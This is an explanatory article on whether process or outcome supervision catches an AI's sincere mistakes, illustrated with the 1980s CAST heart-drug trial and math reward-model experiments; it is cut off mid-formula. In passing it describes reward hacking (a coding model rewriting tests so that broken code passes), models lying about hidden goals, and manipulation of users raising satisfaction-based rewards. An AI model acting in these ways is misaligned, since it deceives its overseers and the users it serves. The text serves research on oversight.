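# Process-based and outcome-based supervision: which one catches an AI's sincere mistakes?

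## What is a sincere mistake, and what are the two kinds of supervision?

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of training or checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In process supervision, a judge (a person or another AI model) scores the system's reasoning steps or proposed actions. Outcome supervision compares the system's final results with a known answer, a test or a later event. Either method can expose careless reasoning and offers some protection against a system that cheats. Sincere mistakes are harder to catch. In these cases, the system has learned something false, reasons well from it and honestly reports its conclusion. A judge who holds the same false belief will see nothing wrong.

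### The heart-drug trial

Doctors treating heart patients in the 1980s were in roughly that position. Many people who survive a heart attack go on to have extra heartbeats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that frequent extra beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. Because the beats were associated with sudden death, doctors reasoned that the drugs should prevent it. Earlier trials had shown no such benefit, but the belief was widespread and prescribing grew.

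The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested the conclusion. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to find one that cut the extra beats by at least 80%. Only patients who responded to a drug in this way entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had passed the first stage by the end of March 1989.

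Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). In April 1989, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs. After late reports came in, the final count was 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives those figures as deaths, but the breakdown that DeMets and Friedman reprint includes eight patients, seven on the drugs and one on placebo, whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped.

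The treatment had passed a check on its reasoning, because most qualified people found the argument for it convincing. It had also passed a check on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result that matters, because heartbeat recordings confirmed that the extra beats were gone. It failed only when somebody checked the result itself by counting deaths.

Counting deaths without a comparison group would not have been enough either. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a paper in *The American Journal of Cardiology*, points out that drug-company records covering more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of the danger. In the trial's own opening stage, every patient took an active drug, so the investigators had nothing to compare the deaths with. When they later added a placebo group to a two-week opening stage for moricizine, they found 17 sudden deaths on the drug and 3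 on placebo. Ground truth is a record of what is the case that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A record of what happened to patients provides ground truth about a treatment only when it includes what would have happened without the treatment.

Some of the people involved may not have been sincere. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) relays the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction, in which experts disagreed a good deal and drug companies manufactured an appearance of agreement. On that account, a panel chair with industry support steered a conference towards accepting suppression of extra heartbeats as sufficient evidence for approval, and even a leading proponent of the theory had warned that only a minority of patients needed the beats suppressed. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is correct and does not test it. If it is, many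 of the doctors who prescribed the drugs were sincerely mistaken, but it is less clear that some of the people who persuaded them were.

### Wrong without lying

In an AI system, a sincere mistake is a false output that follows from what the system has learned to treat as true, with no intent to deceive. A lie differs because the speaker believes something else. A random slip differs because it does not recur. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in five, purely by chance. Ask it five times, take the majority, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. If the model has instead learned that suppressing extra beats prevents death, all five answers will agree and the majority will be as wrong as the first. Errors that recur in the same direction across cases are systematic errors, and neither repetition nor averaging removes them. (Lies can be systematic too, so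 recurrence alone does not show that an error is sincere.)

Sincere mistakes also differ from reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a check in a way the check's designers would reject if they understood it. For example, a coding model is reward hacking when it rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. If the model instead misreads the customer's request and writes a clean program for the wrong task, it has made a sincere mistake. That program will pass the tests without any tampering if the person who wrote them misread the request in the same way.

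Researchers can measure part of this. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy in language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because many tests that claimed to measure honesty were really measuring how much a model knew. They compare the statement *S* that a model makes under pressure, the belief *B* that it gives when nobody is pressing it, and the truth *T*. A lie is a statement with *S* ≠ *B*, made so that the listener will believe *S*. An inaccuracy is *B* ≠ *T*. In this notation a sincere mistake is

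$$S = B \neq T.$$

The procedure covers 1,500 examples. In each, the model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false and, separately, neutral questions about the same fact. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact. A second language model converts each reply into a definite value, and a program compares the values.

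One of the facts is the 2020 US poverty rate, 11.4%. A model that believes this figure but says 5% under pressure is accurate and dishonest. If another model believes the rate is 9% and says so no matter who asks, it is honest but inaccurate. The second model's error doesn't lower its honesty score, which never uses *T*. It appears only in the accuracy score, for which the benchmark's makers had to establish the true answers beforehand.

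The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, all since superseded, Ren and colleagues found that more training computation went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). Larger models also gave more consistent answers, which supports the idea that they hold something like beliefs. But consistency is little evidence that those beliefs are true, because a model can repeat an error as consistently as a fact. Whether language models "believe" anything in the human sense is still disputed. The benchmark defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when it has no incentive to say otherwise, and a sincere mistake requires belief only in that sense.

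Tools that look for deception inside a model have the same limit. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to flag "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model itself believes to be false. In one test, two models issue the same denial of the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest, and the probe separates the two almost perfectly. By this definition, even a true statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model thinks it is untrue. A perfect probe would correctly leave sincere mistakes unflagged, because the model believes what it is saying.

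These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to say it as a reflex, without any underlying belief. When they surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had built to study hidden behaviour and lying, they found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. Some reported failures of lie detectors may therefore involve models that weren't lying.

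### Rewards and reward models

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the training system assigns it a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. People are too slow to score every output, so when rewards are based on human judgement, developers collect a limited set of human scores and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could, or pick the best of several candidates.

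Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge can examine this reasoning as well as the answer, but the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Reward models for reasoning come in two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the solution. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4. The answer is correct, so the solution counts as a success in an ORM's training data, but in a PRM's the crossing-out is labeled wrong. A solution with a right final answer and at least one wrong step contains a trace error. Labeling individual steps takes a lot of work. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset has 800,000 of these labels for mathematical reasoning alone, according to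 the online reference Cairn Wiki.

The heart drugs were the opposite case, in which a respectable argument led to a disastrous result. If a model in 1987 had written out the case for encainide as a chain of thought, a PRM trained on typical cardiologists' step labels would probably have approved every line. An ORM trained on counts of extra heartbeats would also have approved the conclusion. An ORM would have learned to mark the argument down only if its labels came from comparing deaths on the drug with deaths on placebo, and nobody had those labels before the trial.

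### Three meanings of "process-based"

Labelling steps right or wrong is the narrowest practice called "process-based". Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun used the term more broadly in a 2022 essay for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They meant a way of building systems in which designers break a task into subtasks that people understand, and people directly supervise the reasoning on each one. One of their examples is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for candidate papers, checks each one for relevance, study design and risk of bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. People trust the answer because of how the work is structured, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

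A system built this way gives a supervisor many places to look for an error, but the list of subtasks also reflects someone's view of what matters. A review of heart drugs that checked every paper for whether the drug suppressed extra heartbeats, but never for whether the patients lived longer, could have completed each subtask perfectly and still recommended encainide.

Holden Karnofsky discusses process-based systems in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes interprets the proposal as a restriction on training, after clarifying the term with Karnofsky in a long comment thread. On this reading, the AI thinks in isolation, without live internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step, such as sending a certain email. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors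 pause the process and judge how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out. Their judgment is the only training signal and applies only to what the AI did since its previous proposal, so the email's results never affect training.

This arrangement doesn't require anyone to follow the AI's reasoning. The AI could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can inspect, and the method would still count as process-based. Byrnes originally objected that this label seemed close to a trick, because each proposal is itself the outcome of a hidden process. The restriction, now also known as MONA, is meant to avoid rewarding an AI for harmful conduct that happens to work.

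The choice of meaning can affect whether a sincere mistake is caught. A judge who labels steps can see the false premise and might question it. An auditor under Karnofsky's restriction might see only a proposal to prescribe encainide, and the deaths that followed would not count against the proposal in training unless the auditors had learned from some other source that the drug was dangerous. Process supervision in the general sense covers all three practices, since each relies on someone judging reasoning steps or proposed actions.

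Most real systems mix that judgement with results, and Ought treats process and outcome as the ends of a spectrum. One example in the essay is an AI that advises a business. At the outcome end, developers train it on returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. At the process end, it imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them. In between, it imitates decisions that people chose in advance but uses predicted long-term results to pick among options that look about equally good.

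Suppose the supervisor wrongly believes that deep discounts win loyal customers. Under purely outcome-based supervision, poor returns will eventually count against discounts, whereas under purely process-based supervision the adviser learns to recommend them. The mixed version might avoid discounts if its predictions draw on what earlier ones earned, but it cannot restore a better option that the supervisor has already ruled out.

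More outcome-based supervision does not always track the truth better. In the essay's search-engine example, the outcome-based design trains the engine to return documents that users rate highly. The process-based design breaks the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. A mixed design starts from those questions and uses user ratings to set a few of the weights. User ratings are an outcome, but they are only a proxy for whether a document is correct. Under any of these designs, a search engine for cardiologists in 1987 would probably have ranked papers in favour of the heart drugs near the top, because the authors were experts and readers believed them.

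## What could each kind of check detect in principle?

When a supervisor checks both the reasoning behind a piece of work and its result, there are four possible findings.

| | Result right | Result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning looks sound | Passes both checks | Fails only the outcome check (encainide) |
| Reasoning looks unsound | Fails only the process check (crossing out the sixes in 16/64) | Fails both checks |

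Process supervision can catch the pupil's faulty method, which happened to give 1/4 but will fail on most other fractions, and outcome supervision can catch the mistake about the heart drugs. A sincere mistake usually belongs in the top right cell, where the reasoning looks sound but the outcome is bad, at least if the judge shares the false belief. A judge who doubted that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives would have found the same argument flawed and put it in the bottom row.

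A single case can easily land in the wrong column, even though the columns look more objective than the rows. Most of the trial's patients on encainide or flecainide survived, so someone who followed only one of them would probably have recorded a good result for a harmful treatment. How often either check works therefore depends on how many judges or cases the supervisor has, and on whether the errors are random or systematic.

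### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Statisticians split error into bias and variance. Bias is the systematic part, the gap between a model's average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much the model's individual answers spread around that average.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 40% of the time. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.4, which falls 0.6 short of the truth, so the squared bias is 0.36. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Together they equal the error rate:

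$$\underbrace{0.36}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{variance}}=0.60.$$

Averaging 25 answers cuts the variance to about 0.01 and leaves the bias where it was. A majority vote does more damage, because it turns a lean towards the wrong answer into something close to a commitment. The vote is right only if at least 13 of the 25 answers are right, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{i=13}^{25}\binom{25}{i}\,0.4^{i}\,0.6^{25-i}\approx 0.15.$$

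A single answer would have been right 40% of the time. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same vote raises accuracy to about 85%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that, on a two-way question, adding voters makes the majority more accurate if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong. Both his rule and these figures assume that the votes are independent.

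Hard tests contain many questions on which majority voting lowers accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 answers from each of two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The average alone would not have shown these losses. It rose slightly for both models (from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first) because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

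Sometimes a small detail of the input triggers the same error again and again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. In one, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running at low reasoning effort, repeatedly calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. About 82% of its failures on that problem involved the fraction 2/7. Pooling more answers by vote removed accidental failures, so the remaining ones clustered more tightly on such inputs.

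Training can instil this kind of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained four small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly. When the errors were random, the largest model gave 59% to the correct solution, while the other three did not favour it. When one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, none of the four favoured the correct solution. The correct solution was somewhat favoured over a different false rule, which spoiled only one step of the calculation, so consistency does not fully explain the results. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results suggest that sincere mistakes could arise because training filters out errors that contradict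 one another and keeps errors that follow a rule.

Checking whether a model agrees with itself will not expose such an error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a "self-consistent error" if the model repeats it in all 15 further samples. They tested a standard detector that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 at telling inconsistent errors from right answers but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

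### How much of the error is systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the split in larger models. They asked several reasoning models from mid-2025 the same questions, at least 30 times each, and calculated the fraction of the error that was variance, which they call error-incoherence. The rest of the error is systematic. Error-incoherence varied with the task.

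The most consistent pattern was that the systematic share of error shrank as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors on easy general-knowledge questions were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the systematic share stayed level or fell with size, though the trend was noisy. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change.

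Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, which could by itself explain the pattern with length. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had a larger variance share. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. For many questions, a long plausible argument can reach more of the answer options than a short one, so the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

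Variance can also make up a large share of a model's error when the total error is small. RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would count as almost entirely "incoherent" despite making very few errors. In the replies, a co-author of the Hot Mess paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

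The two-answer example shows how a share can distort a trend. If a model is right a fraction *p* of the time, its variance share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p.$$

A model that improved from 40% to 90% right would therefore go from 40% to 90% "incoherent" on that question, although its variance had fallen from 0.24 to 0.09. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in the original paper's scoring code, which uses a logarithmic measure of error. Eight right answers out of nine scored 1.0 for incoherence, the maximum, while the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. They then measured consistency in the data for three model families in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, the largest model in every family was more consistent than the smallest.

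That objection seriously weakens the claim about size. It has less force against the comparison of long and short attempts, where accuracy hardly differed.

The number of sincere mistakes is more informative than their share of all errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors on two quiz datasets across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

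Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one maths benchmark, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time by a factor of 2.7. There were fewer errors, but a vote was less likely to remove those that remained. This doesn't contradict the finding about length, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers.

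All of the bias figures depend on known answers. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from their safety questions, they could still measure how much the replies varied, but not how far those replies were from the truth. A supervisor with no ground truth can likewise measure variation but not bias.

### When judges share the belief

Process supervision can find a systematic error before results are available, if someone notices the false premise. A simple model shows how much this depends on the judges. Suppose the premise appears in the text they read. Each judge shares the false belief with probability *s*, and those who share it never object. A judge who does not share it notices the flaw with probability *d*. The supervisor rejects the work if at least one of *k* judges objects.

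Judges might share the belief together, because they all learned from the same textbook or are copies of one model. Either all of them hold it or none do, and the probability of detection is

$$(1-s)\left(1-(1-d)^k\right).$$

This can never exceed 1 − *s*, however many judges the supervisor adds. If each judge's chance of holding the belief is independent of the others', the probability is instead

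$$1-\left(1-(1-s)d\right)^k,$$

which approaches certainty as *k* grows. With *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, the two cases compare as follows.

| Number of judges | All share the belief or none do | Each holds it independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 39% | 67% |
| 20 | 40% | 99% |

When either all the judges hold the belief or none do, adding fifteen judges to a panel of five barely improves detection. Finding judges who are less likely to hold the belief helps far more. If that probability, *s*, drops from 0.6 to 0.3, such a panel of five detects the mistake 68% of the time.

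Real panels presumably lie between the two columns, and measurements of error overlap vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of a second model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated another judge's confident errors in 96% of verdicts, compared with an expected 50%.

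The result also depends on the rule for combining opinions. If the supervisor rejects work only when a majority of the five judges object, detection is 20% when either all the judges share the belief or none do, and 6% when they are independent. Each independent judge has only a 20% chance of objecting, so the majority is nearly always wrong, as in the voting example. Rejecting work on a single objection avoids this but produces false alarms. If each judge independently objects to sound work one time in ten, a panel of five will reject 41% of it.

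Two of the assumptions could fail, with opposite effects. A judge who holds the belief might question it on seeing it written down, which would raise the ceiling above 1 − *s*. But if the premise never appears in the text, as when an auditor sees only a proposal to prescribe encainide, *d* could be close to zero even for a sceptical judge.

### How many results does it take?

The number of resolved cases, meaning cases whose true result is known, limits what an outcome check can detect. Shared beliefs do not limit it in the same way.

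Suppose a supervisor expects a system to fail 5% of the time, and a false belief has raised the rate to 15%. The supervisor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards agency, approaches problems of this kind by approximating the count of failures with a normal distribution. With *p*₀ as the expected rate and *p*₁ as the actual one, the number of cases needed is

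$$N=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

Here the supervisor needs about 44 cases, or about 3,100 if the false belief raises the failure rate only to 6%. The figure of 44 is a rough approximation. Under one criterion in NIST's handbook, the approximation needs at least five expected failures, which means 100 cases at a 5% rate. An exact calculation gives 52 cases.

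A false belief that matters in one case out of a hundred, and always causes failure there, raises a 5% overall failure rate to only about 6%. A small rise can therefore conceal a serious mistake. A supervisor who already suspected the belief could test only the cases where it matters. Two failures out of two would then be strong evidence, because a 5% failure rate produces that result only once in 400 tries. So a judge who finds a premise doubtful, without knowing whether it is false, can make thousands of outcome measurements unnecessary.

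A supervisor who doesn't suspect any particular weakness can still search for one. The method of Kim and colleagues first samples evenly from all the variants of a problem, then samples more from inputs that resemble the failures. They estimate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million evenly sampled cases. In their most favourable test, which had a less extreme failure rate, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than even sampling to reach the same precision. But it requires the right answer to every problem it tries. A program can supply those answers for school arithmetic, but for few real tasks.

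The figure of 44 also holds only if the supervisor already knows that the normal rate is 5%. If the supervisor has to estimate that rate from a comparison group, as in the heart-drug trial, telling 15% from 5% takes about 110 cases in each group. The cases must also be independent, since failures that share a cause give much less information than the same number of separate failures. More cases won't help if the recorded result is a poor proxy or the answer key contains the same mistake as the AI.

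Even a clear bad result does not show which belief was wrong. The argument for encainide relied on several premises, including that suppressing extra beats prevents death and that the drug does no serious harm of its own. Suppose a doctor was 99% sure of the first premise and 80% sure of the second, considered them independent, and expected excess deaths if and only if at least one was false. Before the trial, the doctor's probability that at least one was false was 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%. After the deaths, the probability that the first premise is false rises only to about 5% (0.01/0.208), while the probability that the second is false rises to about 96% (0.20/0.208).

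The doctor has updated correctly but still holds the belief about extra beats almost as firmly as before. If that belief was the sincere mistake, the doctor would naturally look next for a safer drug that suppresses the beats. The results would begin to count against the belief only after patients had taken that drug too, with a comparison group.

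## What did experiments comparing the two find?

Most experiments that compare process and outcome supervision use mathematics, because researchers know every answer in advance and people can check each line of the working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison on a task in ordinary language. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such problems are far too easy for today's models, but the experiment also measured how often the model reached a right answer through wrong reasoning, which a score on final answers leaves out.

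### Right answers and right reasons

In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, regardless of the reasoning, and trained the model on them. They repeated this cycle five times and used the best model. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. This counts as process supervision because every step of the human solution is a training target. It requires hundreds of tokens (word fragments) of training data per question, compared with one to four for a final answer alone.

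Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a model got wrong. Annotators measured trace error by looking for wrong steps in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. The main results of Uesato and colleagues were as follows.

| What the model learned from | What picked its answer from 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
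| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| An ORM's scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then a PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of supervision produced similar rates of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%). They differed much more in how the models reached the right ones. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers, with no penalty for false steps, correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and gave the right answer, 12.

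The researchers sum up the difference by comparing the best trace error for a model trained directly on final answers, 12.4%, with the 3.8% for their best process-based method. But a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7% when an ORM picked its solutions. Rewarding right answers did little harm to reasoning that the model had already learned from people. The high figures came from models that had seen almost no human reasoning on these problems.

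The annotators also disagreed a good deal, even though they were checking grade-school arithmetic with a correct solution in front of them. The 12.4% is an average over raters. It drops to 2.1% if a trace error counts only when both raters found one, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

### How an outcome-trained model came to check steps

The ORM scored a solution after every step, although its training labels came only from final answers. If a solution ended in a wrong answer, all its steps got the label "incorrect", including the correct ones before the mistake. Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with these training labels and with annotators' labels for each step. The predictions matched the annotators' labels 85% of the time and the training labels only 77% of the time.

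The researchers' explanation is that checking steps is easier than predicting directly whether an answer is right, which would require the ORM to solve the problem internally. In arithmetic, a bad step usually makes the answer wrong, so recognising bad steps is a good way to predict wrong answers. The researchers found a similar pattern when they looked at final steps alone, so the mismatch does not come entirely from early steps, where nobody could tell that the solution would go wrong later.

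This explains the table's most surprising comparison. A model trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, whereas one trained on an ORM's scores had 5.5%. The ORM was itself trained only on final answers, but its scores came close to being a measure of the reasoning.

It could do so because wrong steps in arithmetic rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields. For instance, if the outcome is users' reported satisfaction, manipulating the users may raise it. Nothing in training would then lead a reward model that predicts satisfaction to give manipulation a lower score.

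Reward models also helped identify less trustworthy answers. When the system declined the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining half the problems brought it down to 1.5%. The remaining wrong answers had scored too highly to be declined, and the researchers knew they were wrong only because they had the answer key.

### Harder problems and far more labels

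Uesato's team had fewer than 10,000 step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using about 800,000 labels, a more capable model and a much harder set of problems called MATH. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first wrong step. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

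The team did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. They tested them by best-of-*N* selection: the writing model produces *N* solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The PRM scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimates that the individual steps are correct,

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i} P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct}).$$

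Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 0.90. If one of them drops to 30%, the result is about 0.27, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise good solution a low score.

The PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM did much better than either, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more solutions, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

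Lightman and colleagues also tested the models on science and maths exams released after they had assembled the training data, this time with 100 solutions per problem.

| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
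| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than voting on the three AP exams (taken by American high-school students). Its narrow overall lead over voting comes entirely from the contest problems, which are hard, and voting should be weakest on hard problems.

These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the team had chosen the PRM's examples for their difficulty. Relabelling everything by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large PRM in place of human labellers. They then trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. The large PRM labelled each step in the first version and only the solution as a whole in the second. In the third, a program checked the final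 answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The PRM's single verdict on each solution came next, ahead of the final-answer check, which counts a solution as fully correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. The trend may also explain why Uesato found almost no difference in final answers. A small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels appears once there are enough of them.

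OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents this as good news for safety, arguing that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Safer methods often make a model less capable, but here the safer method also solved more problems. The announcement adds that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond maths. That caveat matters for sincere mistakes because reasoning that humans endorse is reliable only where the humans are right.

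### The answer key behind the step labels

In both experiments, the people who judged the reasoning had ground truth to help them. Uesato's annotators saw a reference solution beside each solution they marked. Lightman's labellers got the correct final answers, which the team said can sometimes help labellers "resolve their own misunderstandings". They did not get worked solutions, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method.

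Known answers also determined which solutions the labellers saw. Lightman and colleagues reasoned that labels on obvious blunders would teach the PRM little, so they looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must have approved at least one bad step in each of these. The labellers found the step, the team retrained the PRM on the new labels, and they repeated the process for ten rounds in all. Only about 14% of the solutions in the finished dataset end in a right answer. In the small-scale experiments, one label on a solution chosen in a similar way was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary labels.

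This procedure efficiently finds mistakes that a judge accepts. It works only when the correct answers are known, since without them a convincing wrong solution looks the same as a convincing right one.

In one of the published examples, the finished PRM approved a step containing such a mistake. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible pairs of moves. In the faulty step, it reasoned that Alice and Bob must exchange balls of the same colour, so the five colours give five favourable pairs and a probability of 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she sent and can return either, so there are ten favourable pairs and the probability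 is 1/3.

A human reading that solution could easily approve it too. But someone who has been told that the answer is 1/3 knows that the argument has a flaw and only has to find it. Knowing the answer gives even a judge who shares the false belief a reason to doubt a step that looks right. If a cardiologist in 1987 had read the respectable argument for encainide together with the death counts from 1989, they would have known to look for the bad premise.

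In these experiments, both kinds of supervision relied on known correct answers, and process-based supervision also had people locate the errors. The results show that a reward model learns more from labels that show where a solution went wrong than from labels that show only that it did. They provide little evidence about how well judges would catch a mistake if they had no answer key and shared the AI's false belief.

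The exam results show that what the PRM learned from anchored labels carried over to new problems and even to neighbouring subjects. It picked solutions without access to the answers, and nearly half of the problems were in chemistry and physics, although all its step labels came from maths. However, the scores do not show whether it caught mistakes that its labellers would also have made without the answers. Labels on maths steps are very unlikely to have corrected a false premise about what heart drugs do.

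### Do results contain enough information?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that results alone need not be a fundamentally poorer source of information, even if step labels teach more. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each a sequence of situations and actions. The record includes the true reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total reward under outcome supervision.

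The method estimates a reward for each step by finding values whose sums best fit the recorded totals. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses these estimates as if they were measured rewards. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a task has two steps. The first can be A or B, both of which lead to the same situation, and the second can be C or D. The recorded totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for A then D, and 4 for B then C. Replacing A with B lowers the total by 1, and replacing C with D lowers it by 2, so B then D must be worth 2, even though nobody has tried it.

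The theorem limits how far the estimated value $\hat J$ of a strategy π can be from its true value *J*. With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

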